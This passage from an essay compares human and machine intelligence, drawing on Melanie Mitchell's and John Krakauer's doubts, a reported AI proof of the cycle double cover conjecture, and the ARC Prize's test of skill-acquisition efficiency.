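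They do accept, however, that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. That is enough for the original argument about Deep Blue, but it doesn't settle how people compare with a system such as Astra, which is ahead of them in some domains and behind in others.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer organised a meeting on the subject in spring 2026. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that cognitive scientists mean much more by intelligence than solving tasks, and that success on benchmarks often doesn't carry over to the real world. Krakauer doubts that AI will match the kind of innovation that took people to the Moon, and thinks art and science are especially hard to reduce to a list of tasks.

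Mitchell's doubt is easier to test, since it would weaken if high scores reliably predicted good work in ordinary jobs. Krakauer would presumably want a machine to find its own question and follow it to something that other scientists or artists valued. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem from the 1970s. A correct proof would be a remarkable achievement, but people chose the problem, and a proof is easier to judge than a novel.

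ARC Prize sets the strictest standard, since it requires a machine to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine fails if there is even one kind of task that untrained people learn easily and it doesn't. The foundation intends to keep looking for such tasks and to build new tests around them. The results are good evidence of whether a gap remains between humans and machines, but little evidence of its size, because the designers deliberately look for whatever current machines do worst.
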